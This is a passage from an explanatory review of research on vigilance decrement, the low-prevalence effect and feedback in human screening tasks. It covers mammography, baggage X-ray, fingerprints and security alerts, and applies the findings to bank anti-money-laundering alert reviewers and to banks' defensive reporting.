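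Recent laboratory work suggests that the decline comes from a stricter criterion and more lapses. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first and last four minutes of an online task. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only very weak evidence of lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, found much the same in a preregistered replication. The two studies share two authors and a type of task, so they aren't fully independent. But *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of 553 people's results on a different task, also attributes the decline to these two causes.

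According to one argument in the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, people become stricter more because of motivation and effort than because of tired senses. If so, a reviewer in the late afternoon may still be able to recognize a suspicious file but be less inclined to pursue it.

### When the target stays on the screen

The double jump in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment, so an observer who looked away at that point missed it. An alert file stays open until the reviewer decides, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for a minute can reread the transactions. A short lapse will usually slow the review rather than cause a missed true positive. A lapse does harm only if the reviewer closes the file without going back over what they skipped.

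Taylor-Phillips and her co-authors suggest that their mammogram readers might not behave like radar operators because they could look at an image for as long as they needed and decide when to take a break. The readers may also have cared more about finding cancer than a volunteer cares about watching a clock hand, and mammograms are more varied to look at.

Some evidence that attention fades during a session comes from a 2014 review in which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalyzed six laboratory studies of radiology staff. The share of abnormal scans that readers detected fell most over the session, by 41 percentage points, in a study of 100 chest CT scans that scrolled past at a fixed speed. It fell by 8 points with 100 chest X-rays and by 1 point, which was not significant, with 60 X-rays of possible fractures. Sessions of 27 or 50 mammograms showed no significant fall, and detection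 rose in the shorter ones.

The CT result can't be attributed to the fixed speed alone, because this was also one of the longest sessions and each scan contained 20 images. Between 41 and 76 percent of the cases in these studies were abnormal, so we can also learn little from them about work in which targets are rare. Ordinary breast screening provides better evidence on that.

### CO-OPS and a million mammograms

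In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally in the same order. If readers tire toward the end of a batch, both will perform worst on the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned a randomized trial to test whether it would help to have one reader work through the batch backwards. In half of the comparison batches, both readers worked backwards, so that the direction didn't reveal which group a batch belonged to. The trial was large enough to show a difference of one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women.

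The remedy, having the two readers work in opposite orders, made no significant difference to cancer detection. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centers. Readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2 fewer to 4 more cancers detected per 10,000 women with opposite orders, which excludes the benefit the researchers had hoped for. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often women were called back for tests or how often readers disagreed.

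This null result doesn't prove that readers stay equally alert. The batches were short, with half containing 35 women or fewer, and reading 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes. At most centers the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, although the result was the same at the 16 centers that prevented this. An unplanned analysis did find that individual readers wanted to recall fewer women for further tests as a batch went on. The share fell from 6.4 percent at the first case to 4.6 percent at the fortieth, while their cancer detection hardly changed.

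The 2024 study followed up this finding over longer sessions, using data on about 1.07 million of the women and 360 readers. It tracks how many cases a reader had examined since their last 20-minute gap between decisions. It also counts cancers that caused symptoms within three years, which the trial's first results could not include. Screening found 8,761 cancers and another 2,046 appeared later, so it caught about 81 percent.

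Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that the recall rate fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.99 percent at the 40th case, 3.69 percent at the 100th and 3.24 percent at the 200th. The average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. They found no significant change in cancer detection over 200 cases, which take most readers more than two hours to review. They concluded that readers became more accurate by raising fewer false alarms.

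The fall in recalls is probably real. Both readers recalled fewer women as they went on, even though they worked through the same batch in opposite orders, so the fall can't be due to healthier women coming later. It also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so it isn't due to fast readers who recall few women working for longer.

The conclusion about detection is less certain. Every five additional cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8 percent in the odds, with an interval from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. The data are therefore compatible with no loss or a modest one.

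A stricter criterion would produce a modest loss in detection. The share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 95.3 percent in the first 30 cases of the day to 96.5 percent in cases 91 to 200. If readers' ability to tell cancers from healthy cases stayed constant, their criterion rose by about 0.14. A reader who started by catching 81 percent of cancers would then catch about 77 percent, a loss well within the study's margin of error. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favor a criterion shift. They propose that time on task, much like low prevalence in Wolfe and Van Wert's account, leads readers to stop looking sooner and demand more evidence.

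A Norwegian study did find a loss. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. In their model, the share of cancers radiologists caught fell from 88.6 percent at the 10th case to 85.9 percent at the 150th and 82.4 percent at the 300th. False positives also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 percent of readings.

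The Norwegian percentages overstate how many cancers radiologists catch, because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had spotted it. Some of the decline may be due to the order of the cases. Staff sometimes told radiologists about suspicious images in advance, and the first three readings of a batch contained about twice as many detected cancers as readings after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left those first three readings out of the model, but obvious cancers may still have come early more often. The rate of detected cancers in their model fell by about a tenth between the 10th and 200th cases, close to the 8 percent implied by the English data, so the two studies look less contradictory than their conclusions suggest.

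### What breaks change

Readers in England were more willing to recall women after a break, especially a long one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the recall rate started at about 5 percent after at least eight hours away, and at 4.7 percent when they also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. It then fell at a similar pace in both cases. A short break therefore only partly reset the readers' threshold for recall.

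Whether a break helps depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The readers recalled more healthy women after a break without detecting measurably more cancers, so the study recommends that screening services let readers work without interruption for up to 200 cases if they wish. This advice suits a task in which readers flag several healthy women for each cancer they find. It would suit a bank less well if its reviewers had already become too reluctant to escalate alerts, since more escalations might then be welcome. The readers also chose when to take breaks, so the results don't show how well they would have read if someone had made them continue when tired.

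Airports offer a more direct comparison. European rules limit continuous X-ray screening of cabin baggage to 20 minutes, after which screeners rest or change tasks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 screeners at an international airport, who were permitted to work for up to an hour, with 19 others who kept to the usual limit. Over four months, the two groups inspected 436,512 images. Software inserted pictures of forbidden items into some of the images so the researchers could count misses.

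The groups detected almost the same share of these items, 85.5 percent with longer sessions and 85.7 percent with the usual ones. Within the longer sessions, detection fell only when screeners had to inspect many bags per minute. The screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on. But the longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, partly because screeners could end them early. Afterwards, 15 of the screeners said it became difficult to continue after 39 minutes on average.

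Buser and colleagues report that an earlier airport study, Meuter and Lacherez (2016), also found that workload mattered. Detection was stable when screeners saw few bags per minute, but above 5.4 bags per minute it fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample of 1,482 screeners and found a small decline even within sessions of about 20 minutes. The decline was again steeper under a high workload. Differences between individual screeners were much larger than the effect of time.

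In Latscha's data, screeners spent less and less time on the items they missed, but about the same time on those they found. This fits better with giving up sooner than with running out of attention, which should have made them slower. Both groups of researchers favor Rubinstein's (2020) theory that people unconsciously save effort during long searches by spending less time on each item. Neither group could measure false alarms properly, however, so they can't tell how much of the decline was due to a stricter criterion.

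The evidence for fixed breaks is weak. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* tested professional screeners in an hour-long simulation. A 10-minute break every 20 minutes made the work less distressing but didn't improve performance. Buser and colleagues report that a similar simulation with novices found no difference between fixed and freely chosen breaks. They also describe one of the few longer experiments, in which Ghylin and colleagues (2007) had professionals screen simulated baggage for four hours. Hits, false alarms and response times were lower after the first hour, which again looks like a stricter criterion.

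### Hours of alerts at minutes per file

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file gets through about 42 alerts in seven hours. An English mammogram reader usually reaches the 40th case within half an hour. If making more decisions makes people stricter, a whole day of alerts corresponds to the first part of a reading session. If the hours matter, the reviewer's day is far longer than anything in the mammogram or airport data. The existing studies don't show whether decisions or hours matter, because the number of cases and the time spent rose together.

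Reviewers most likely close alerts somewhat faster and more readily as the day goes on, and miss slightly more true positives. Suppose a reviewer's criterion rises by 0.14, as the English readers' apparently did, and sensitivity stays the same. The reviewer in the table above, who misses 20 percent of true positives in the morning, would then miss about 24 percent and escalate about 16 harmless alerts instead of 19. That increase of about 4 points in misses would be much smaller than the 18-point difference that Evans and colleagues found between the clinic and the laboratory.

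The effect could be larger in alert review because a long file gives a tired reviewer more opportunities to skip something. There is a hint of this in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study in which accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans, perhaps because each scan contained more images than a mammogram. Daily targets may also matter. Reviewers work more slowly than baggage screeners, but one who is behind on a quota late in the day has the same reason to hurry as a screener with a long line of bags. The effect could be smaller for reviewers who can pause, reread and switch between files, because they have more control over their work than most participants in vigilance experiments had.

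A limit of 20 or 30 minutes would make little sense here, since the reviewer would finish only two or three files before each break. Freely chosen breaks and less pressure late in the day have better, though still indirect, support. None of the studies above measured how closures or escalations in banking, fraud or security operations vary by hour or queue position, so all of this is inferred from studies of people reading images. A bank with time-stamped decisions could repeat the English analysis of recall rates on its own escalations. To repeat the analysis of missed cancers, it would also need to know which closed alerts were true positives.

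## Do effects found with images apply to written case files?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people searching pictures, whereas an alert reviewer reads records and judges whether an innocent explanation is good enough. The low-prevalence effect isn't confined to picture searches, since people also miss a larger share of items when those items are rare in face matching, fingerprint comparison and email handling. But the effect often disappears, and sometimes reverses, when people don't learn whether their answers were right. Reviewers seldom learn this about the alerts they close, so we can't assume the laboratory results apply to banks.

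### How a file differs from a picture

A reviewer who spends minutes rather than seconds on each file should rarely enter the wrong decision by accident, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But the extra time may not change how much evidence the reviewer demands. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the criterion shift between searches with no time limit, a limit of 8 to 12 seconds, and a limit under 6 seconds. Even the searches with no limit were probably far shorter than an alert review, though.

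A file also contains many records, which should strengthen the effect because the reviewer has more opportunities to stop too soon. Wolfe describes a similar problem in radiology, where readers of chest CT scans scroll through a stack of images instead of looking at one. There are signs that more of their misses come from never looking at the target, perhaps because they overestimate how much of the stack they have covered. In one experiment, researchers placed a picture of a gorilla across five images of a chest scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists looking for small white lung nodules failed to report it. A reviewer checking a year of transactions for cash deposits could likewise overlook a series of odd wire transfers.

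Whether a customer's behavior is suspicious depends partly on intent, which no single transaction can settle, whereas a bag either contains a gun or doesn't. When many files are ambiguous, a small change in the criterion alters many decisions. Ambiguity should therefore strengthen the low-prevalence effect if reviewers become stricter, and the opposite effect if they become more lenient. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) points out that nobody has systematically compared tasks that have a clear right answer with tasks that don't. It also suggests studying how prevalence affects doctors who combine images with a patient's history, which would be closer to what an alert reviewer does.

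Finally, software has already flagged every file that the reviewer sees. This should weaken the effect to the extent that it makes true positives more common than they are among all customers. The alert also shows the reviewer where to look first, which should weaken the effect further. But the harmless customers who remain are those whose transactions resemble laundering. They are harder to tell from true positives, and harder files lead to more misses at the same prevalence. A reviewer may also come to distrust software that is usually wrong. Overall, flagging could either weaken or strengthen the effect.

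### Faces, fingerprints and emails

Checking a face against an identity document involves comparison rather than a search for an object. In an experiment by the psychologists Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger, described by Medical Xpress (2014), volunteers judged more than 200 pairs of photographs. Each pair combined a recent portrait with a student ID photo up to seven years old. The two photos showed different people in either 50 or 10 percent of pairs. Volunteers missed about 20 percent of mismatches when they were common. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* puts the miss rate for common mismatches slightly higher, at 25 percent, and the rate for rare ones at nearly 50 percent.

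The volunteers had no time limit, so haste can't easily explain this result. *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the errors persisted even when Papesh and Goldinger warned people after mistakes, told them to deliberate carefully and let them reconsider. Weatherford and colleagues found a criterion shift in their own experiment with 91 students, in which mismatches made up 20, 50 or 80 percent of the pairs. The low-prevalence effect was larger in their later experiments, which used photographs taken months or years apart, so even two pictures of the same person could look different. This fits the idea that ambiguity strengthens the effect.

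Experience doesn't seem to prevent such errors. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs. But research on faces is less consistent than research on visual search. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies in which rare mismatches made no significant difference to performance, although one still found a shift in the criterion.

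Fingerprint comparison gives a clearer result. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Growns and Kukucka in which untrained people compared 100 pairs of prints. Participants more often mistook prints from different people for matches when only a tenth of the pairs were of that kind, and more often overlooked matches when only a tenth of the pairs came from the same person. Prevalence shifted their criterion for declaring a match but did not change d′, the measure of how well they could tell matches from non-matches.

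Growns and colleagues then tested about 110 forensic science trainees and a similar number of novices. Participants mistook 45 percent of the non-matching pairs for matches when half of all pairs were non-matching, and 70 percent when only a tenth were. The share of true matches they wrongly rejected fell from 29 to 13 percent. The trainees were somewhat better at telling the pairs apart, but prevalence affected them as much as it affected the novices.

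This experiment also suggests that slower, more orderly work may not prevent the effect. Participants rated five aspects of each pair before answering, and the session of 100 pairs took about an hour, or roughly half a minute per pair. Half of them rated the similarity of the prints area by area, which did not reduce the effect. A reviewer who works through a checklist may therefore still demand too much evidence afterwards. However, all participants learned after each pair whether they were right, feedback that a bank can't offer its reviewers.

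In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job that involved sensitive personal information. Cyberattacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, much as it did in the Airport Scanner game.

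At 1 percent prevalence, each participant encountered only about three attacks. Few alert queues have true positives that rare, if EY's figures are typical. The participants also had clerical work to do, so an attack could succeed because they were thinking about something else. An alert reviewer's only task is to decide whether each file is suspicious. The email experiment shows that prevalence matters when people handle messages, but it probably overstates the risk for a typical alert queue.

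### An experiment with written security alerts

The closest parallel to alert review comes from computer security, where monitoring software also produces many false alerts and junior analysts decide which ones to pass on. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports on 51 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university, who decided whether to escalate 50 alerts. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86 percent were false for the other. Nobody told the participants how reliable the system was or whether their decisions were correct.

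Every alert in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Each alert listed the cities, the successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the probability that the user had disguised their location with a virtual private network. In one true alert, someone logged in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart through ordinary home providers. In one false alert, the user was in London and their phone had briefly connected through its home network in Miami. Participants could consult a guide with typical travel times and advice, which included a warning that a few, many or all of the alerts might be false.

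| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per participant | 25 | 7 |
| True alerts escalated, average | 78% | 69% |
| True alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| False alerts escalated, average (calculated from overall accuracy) | about 28% | about 23% |
| Escalated alerts that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alert | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

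The difference in the share of true alerts that participants escalated was not statistically significant, and its direction depends on whether you compare averages or medians. Precision, the share of escalated alerts that were true, fell by a large and significant amount, but it would have fallen even if both groups had behaved the same way. If the second group had escalated 78 percent of its 7 true alerts and 28 percent of its 43 false ones, as the first group did, only about 31 percent of its escalations would have been true. That is close to the actual median of 33 percent, so the fall doesn't show that false alerts made people worse at the task.

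The averages imply a slightly stricter criterion, with c rising from about −0.1 to 0.1. In the fingerprint experiment, which had a similar gap in prevalence but gave feedback, the criterion moved by about 0.66. The low-prevalence effect may therefore have been weak. It may also have been absent, because one missed alert changed a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points in the second group, and the two groups saw different sets of alerts.

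Participants in the second group also took longer over each alert, whereas visual searchers usually give up sooner when targets are rare. The participants may have been checking more carefully, or false alerts, which were more common in this group, may take longer to dismiss. One participant in the group saw only a few clear threats but "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed". A volunteer can be this cautious because nobody has to investigate the escalated alerts, but a bank's investigators would soon complain about a reviewer who did the same.

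Rarity may also do harm by giving people less practice at recognizing true positives. The security-alert paper describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which people trained on alerts that were 52 or 12 percent true, then judged the same set of alerts, 32 percent of which were true. Those who trained on more true alerts found more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms. A criterion shift can't produce both improvements, so these people must have become better at telling true alerts from false ones. A reviewer who has seen hardly any true positives may need more examples as well as a more lenient criterion.

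### Alarms that are usually false

Research on alarms suggests another reason why reviewers might close true positives. After many false alarms, people respond less often or more slowly to the next one, a pattern called the cry-wolf effect. It involves trust in whatever raised the alarm, rather than the expectations about a file's contents involved in the low-prevalence effect. The two effects are hard to separate in an alert queue because the share of false alerts determines both how rare true positives are and how trustworthy the software seems.

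*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarizes experiments by Bliss and others in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, and people responded to about that percentage of alarms. This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who has no other information. If an alarm is right 25 percent of the time, responding to a random quarter of alarms catches a quarter of the real emergencies and is the correct response 62.5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be correct 75 percent of the time, and responding to every alarm would catch every emergency.

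In a queue where 5 percent of alerts are true positives, pure matching would mean escalating 5 of every 100 alerts at random, which would catch one in twenty true positives. Reviewers who read the files will do much better. But they might still treat the usual number of escalations as the right number, and hesitate to escalate a seventh suspicious file in a week when they normally escalate three.

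How people respond to an alarm depends largely on whether they can check it. In the same body of research, people who couldn't check tended to respond either to all alarms or to none. Those who could check did so more often when they knew the system was unreliable, and they took longer to respond. People who review money-laundering alerts can check them, which should protect them from the crudest form of the cry-wolf effect. This protection is weakest for a first-level reviewer whose file contains little beyond the flagged transactions and an old customer profile.

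Prescribing software often warns doctors about possible drug interactions and allergies, and doctors override most of these warnings. A high override rate doesn't show that they have stopped paying attention, because many of the warnings don't matter for the particular patient. The rate at which a bank closes alerts is ambiguous for the same reason. Evidence of a cry-wolf effect would have to show that people dismiss a larger share of the *important* warnings when unimportant ones become more common.

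### When a rare category widens

All of these effects would make reviewers too reluctant to escalate, but there is good evidence for a shift in the other direction. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which people widened a category when its members became rare. The first study used colored dots like those in the feedback experiment described earlier, and students began to call some purplish dots blue once blue dots became rarer. This happened even when the researchers warned people of the change, and when they instructed and paid them to stay consistent.

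The seventh study is the most relevant because it used written material and a question without a clear answer. Participants acted as a research ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies, which other people had rated from very ethical to very unethical. For some participants, unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96. They then rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start, while participants who saw a constant mix did not.

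Levari and colleagues suggest that people judge each case against the others they have recently seen. An alert reviewer who sees only mild cases for a month might likewise find a mildly odd one suspicious. The bank would then catch more true positives but also investigate more innocent customers. It could also fail to notice a real decline in laundering.

These results apply best to a reviewer whose queue has recently come to contain a smaller share of true positives. In the studies, the category became rare partway through a session that had begun with many examples. Something similar might happen when a bank lowers a threshold and adds many harmless alerts to the queue, or when a reviewer moves from retail banking to the markets business, where alerts worth investigating are much rarer. A reviewer who has worked on the same queue for years has no recent period of frequent true positives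 to compare with the current alerts.

### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Levari and colleagues found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, possibly because they did not tell participants whether each answer was right. As the second section described, Lyu and colleagues made people stricter about the same colored dots by giving feedback and more lenient by withholding it. With feedback, some people judged a few of the bluest dots not to be blue once blue became rare, so the change went beyond borderline cases.

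Researchers have since compared the two conditions in other tasks. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), about 100 people searched for a letter with feedback and about 100 others searched without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* tested many online volunteers on pictures of skin lesions. Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, at recognizing abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukemia.

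| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Colored dots (Lyu and colleagues) | Stricter | More lenient |
| Letters (Cox) | More misses | No reliable change in misses, more false alarms |
| Skin lesions (*How one block of trials influences the next*) | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Blood cells (Lyu and colleagues) | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Fingerprints (Growns and Kukucka) | Stricter | No reliable change |

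Feedback made people stricter in every task, but withholding it made them clearly more lenient only with the dots and, to some extent, the letters. According to the blood-cell study, three studies of face matching without feedback also had mixed results. One found a more lenient criterion, another a slight shift in that direction, and the third no significant change. The most likely result of withholding feedback is therefore that people barely react to a change in prevalence, not that the low-prevalence effect reverses.

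Bank reviewers may become stricter even if they don't learn which closures were wrong, because knowing that targets are rare can also make people stricter. Trueblood and colleagues told novices and experts the share of abnormal cells before each block of images, and both groups became stricter when that share was low, without any feedback on their answers. The radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory also had no immediate feedback, but they knew that few women in a screening program have cancer.

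Lyu and colleagues suggest that the professionals in the blood-cell study had learned at work to expect few abnormal cells. Nobody told them how common abnormal cells would be in the study. Half of the cells were abnormal, but the professionals who started without feedback used a strict criterion for calling a cell abnormal from the beginning. Novices who also started without feedback had no such bias.

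### Reviewers who don't learn about their misses

Experienced alert reviewers are in much the same position as these professionals. They know that most alerts are harmless, which should make them stricter about what they escalate. They also rarely hear about wrong closures, so it should be hard to notice if they have become too strict.

In the blood-cell study, a strict criterion persisted without feedback. Twelve novices first worked with feedback, and by the end of that phase only 20 percent of the cells were abnormal. They then judged 120 cells without feedback, half of them abnormal. Their average criterion was 0.83 over the first 60 cells and 0.91 over the last 60, so they showed no sign of adjusting to the higher share. If a bank improves its software so that a larger share of alerts are true positives, reviewers may keep closing files as readily as before.

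The feedback reviewers get may also be lopsided. An investigator can tell a reviewer that an escalated alert was harmless, but can't report a miss that no one has discovered. If reviewers hear mostly about their false alarms, they have a reason to require more evidence before escalating and little reason to require less. The experiments above don't test this directly, because they gave people feedback on every answer or on none. Lyu and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback were unknown. Caruso and colleagues found that performance summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect on the criterion shift, but all six of their estimates came from a single publication.

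Whether reviewers escalate too many files or too few may therefore depend on their experience. A new reviewer who has not yet learned how rare true positives are might respond to a run of harmless files by escalating milder and milder cases. An experienced reviewer, who expects most files to be harmless and remembers escalations that came to nothing, is more likely to close a file that needed further review.

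## Do bank reviewers learn to close alerts by default?

A reviewer could easily learn that closing is the safe choice. Most closures are right, reviewers rarely hear about the wrong ones, and an escalation makes work for a colleague who may reject it. A reviewer closes by default when the decision no longer depends much on what the file contains. A reviewer with a strict criterion, by contrast, still reads the file and escalates if the evidence is strong enough.

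No one has shown that bank reviewers learn to close alerts by default. In an experiment, anti-money-laundering staff were more inclined to suspect innocent people than to clear guilty ones, and economists have long argued that banks report too much. But both the experiment and the economists' argument concern decisions that differ from a first reviewer's. Official records describe alerts that staff closed badly, but those staff worked in such poor conditions that the rarity of true positives may have played no part.

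### Learning from harmless alerts

People treat a rare event differently depending on whether they learned about it by reading or from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered 100 students in Israel choices between two options with different payoffs. Half of the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, and each click drew one payoff from the option behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for money.

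One of the six choices resembles an alert reviewer's. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Escalating an alert is like the sure loss because it always takes some work, while closing one is like the gamble because it usually does no harm but occasionally goes badly wrong. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent accepted the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by clicking. Each group had only 25 students, but all six differences were in the direction expected if experience leads people to give rare events too little weight, and five were statistically significant.

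Hertwig and colleagues gave two reasons. The students clicked a median of 15 times per choice, so many saw the rare loss less often than its probability implied, or never. All 12 of these students took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent payoffs. The payoffs in the second half of their clicks predicted 75 percent of their choices, compared with 59 percent for those in the first half.

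Short runs of alerts without a true positive can also mislead reviewers. If 2 percent of alerts are true positives, the chance that 20 in a row contain none is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. At 5 percent prevalence, it is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. At ten minutes per file, 20 alerts take about half a day, so a reviewer will often spend a whole morning without seeing a true positive. However, someone who handles 42 alerts a day has only about a 1 percent chance of going a five-day week without one at 2 percent prevalence, and almost no chance at 5 percent.

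Researchers disagree about whether more experience would correct the bias. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the result to sampling error. On this view, the students had seen too few payoffs, and the bias should fade in a reviewer who has seen thousands of alerts. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. Telling people the odds may not prevent this. In later experiments, people who knew the odds started out preferring a sure loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but they switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

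### What a reviewer hears afterwards

The students saw every loss they drew, but a reviewer's feedback may be lopsided, as the previous section noted. Suppose the reviewer from the first section, who catches 4 of every 5 true positives at 5 percent prevalence, handles 9,000 alerts a year.

| Decision | Number per year | What the reviewer hears |
|---|---|---|
| Correct closure | 6,840 | Nothing |
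| Miss | 90 | Almost always nothing |
| Hit | 360 | An investigator agrees |
| False alarm | 1,710 | An investigator disagrees |

If one miss in 50 comes to light, the reviewer hears about roughly two misses a year. If investigators report back on every escalation, the reviewer also hears about 1,710 false alarms and 360 hits. The hits are some encouragement, but false alarms outnumber them about five to one, and the hits reflect a colleague's opinion, not the outcome of a case. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, note that national authorities don't regularly give bank staff feedback on the reports they file. Weather forecasters, by contrast, may find out every day whether they were right.

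Yet people who get such one-sided feedback keep looking for targets. *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* (2018) describes a passenger-screening task in which some people got feedback only when they decided to search a passenger. When targets were moderately or very common, they searched fewer passengers than people who got feedback on every decision. When 10 percent of passengers were targets, they searched more, apparently to explore. Their decisions were only slightly worse than those of people with full feedback.

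*Constructivist Coding*, another experiment on selective feedback, found no loss of performance. It also found that people reconstruct their experience partly from what they know about the task in general, rather than only from the outcomes they observe. This could mislead a reviewer who knows that most alerts are harmless, because every unchecked closure would seem correct.

Bank reviewers probably have less reason than people in a screening experiment to escalate an alert just to learn whether it is suspicious, because they may not find out for weeks and a manager may judge them poorly if their escalations are often rejected.

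Reviewers could also make the opposite mistake and escalate too much, if they judge a file by how suspicious it looks and forget how rare true positives are. In the example, only 4 of the 23 files that look suspicious enough to escalate are true positives, or 17 percent. Someone who ignored prevalence would put the figure at 80 percent, because true positives are four times as likely as harmless files to look this suspicious. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in *Mental Models and Learning*, found in a laboratory experiment that people kept making this mistake, known as base-rate neglect, even as they received more feedback.

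### Are anti-money-laundering staff too suspicious?

Ogbeide and his co-authors tested 80 bank employees with an average of 6.7 years' experience in anti-money-laundering work and 75 postgraduate business students with none. The participants came from 13 countries. Each read 12 short cases based on real ones, half of which had ended in a conviction for money laundering. For each case, they judged whether it contained suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction and stated how sure they were, from 50 to 100 percent.

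The bank staff were right 50.1 percent of the time and the students 51.2 percent, so neither group did meaningfully better than a coin toss. Both groups were about 70 percent sure of their answers on average. Even when the bank staff were completely certain, they were right only about 65 percent of the time.

In individual cases, the bank staff answered "suspicious" about 66 percent of the time, whether or not the case had ended in a conviction. This produced roughly 317 false positives and 162 false negatives. These rates imply a d′ of about zero and a criterion, c, of about −0.4, meaning they leaned toward answering "suspicious". If bank staff reviewed their alerts the same way, they would escalate far too many.

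But the participants, like the volunteers in the security-alert experiment, could be suspicious without creating work for anyone. Half of the cases were true positives by the study's definition, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when true positives are rare. Ogbeide and colleagues also gave eight of the 12 cases a high-risk customer, product and location.

A court's verdict is also a poor test of whether suspicion was justified. In one case that didn't end in a conviction, a money-transfer company deposited $3.7 million in cash in more than 400 transactions, then sent the money abroad, mainly to a currency exchange business in Pakistan. The company kept records of its clients' identities, but 76 percent of the bank staff still found the case suspicious. It would have been reasonable for a reviewer to pass such an alert on for a closer look. The experiment is good evidence that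 bank staff couldn't predict convictions from short descriptions, but weaker evidence that they suspect too many people.

### Why banks file too many reports

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses an economic model to explain defensive reports, which banks file to protect themselves from regulators. In the model, the government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that later leads to a laundering conviction, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts explains why banks raise so many false alarms, whereas the cry-wolf effect discussed earlier is about people who stop responding to them.

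In the model, a bank that examines a transaction gets either a high signal, which points to laundering, or a low one. Let α be the share of transactions that are laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. After a low signal, the probability of laundering is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

With an α of 5 percent and a δ of 80 percent, which match the reviewer in the first section, β₀ is 1.3 percent. The corresponding probability after a high signal is 17 percent. In simplified form, the bank should file a report if

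probability of laundering × chance of a conviction if unreported × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose the authorities prove one in ten unreported cases and a report costs the bank $500. If the fine is $100,000, the expected cost of not reporting is about $1,700 after a high signal and $130 after a low one, so the bank reports only transactions with a high signal. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is about $1,300 even after a low signal, so the bank reports everything. The reports then contain no useful information, because the authorities can't tell from them which transactions had a high signal.

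Takáts notes that US fines and reports rose over the previous ten years while money laundering prosecutions fell, as the model predicts. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report.

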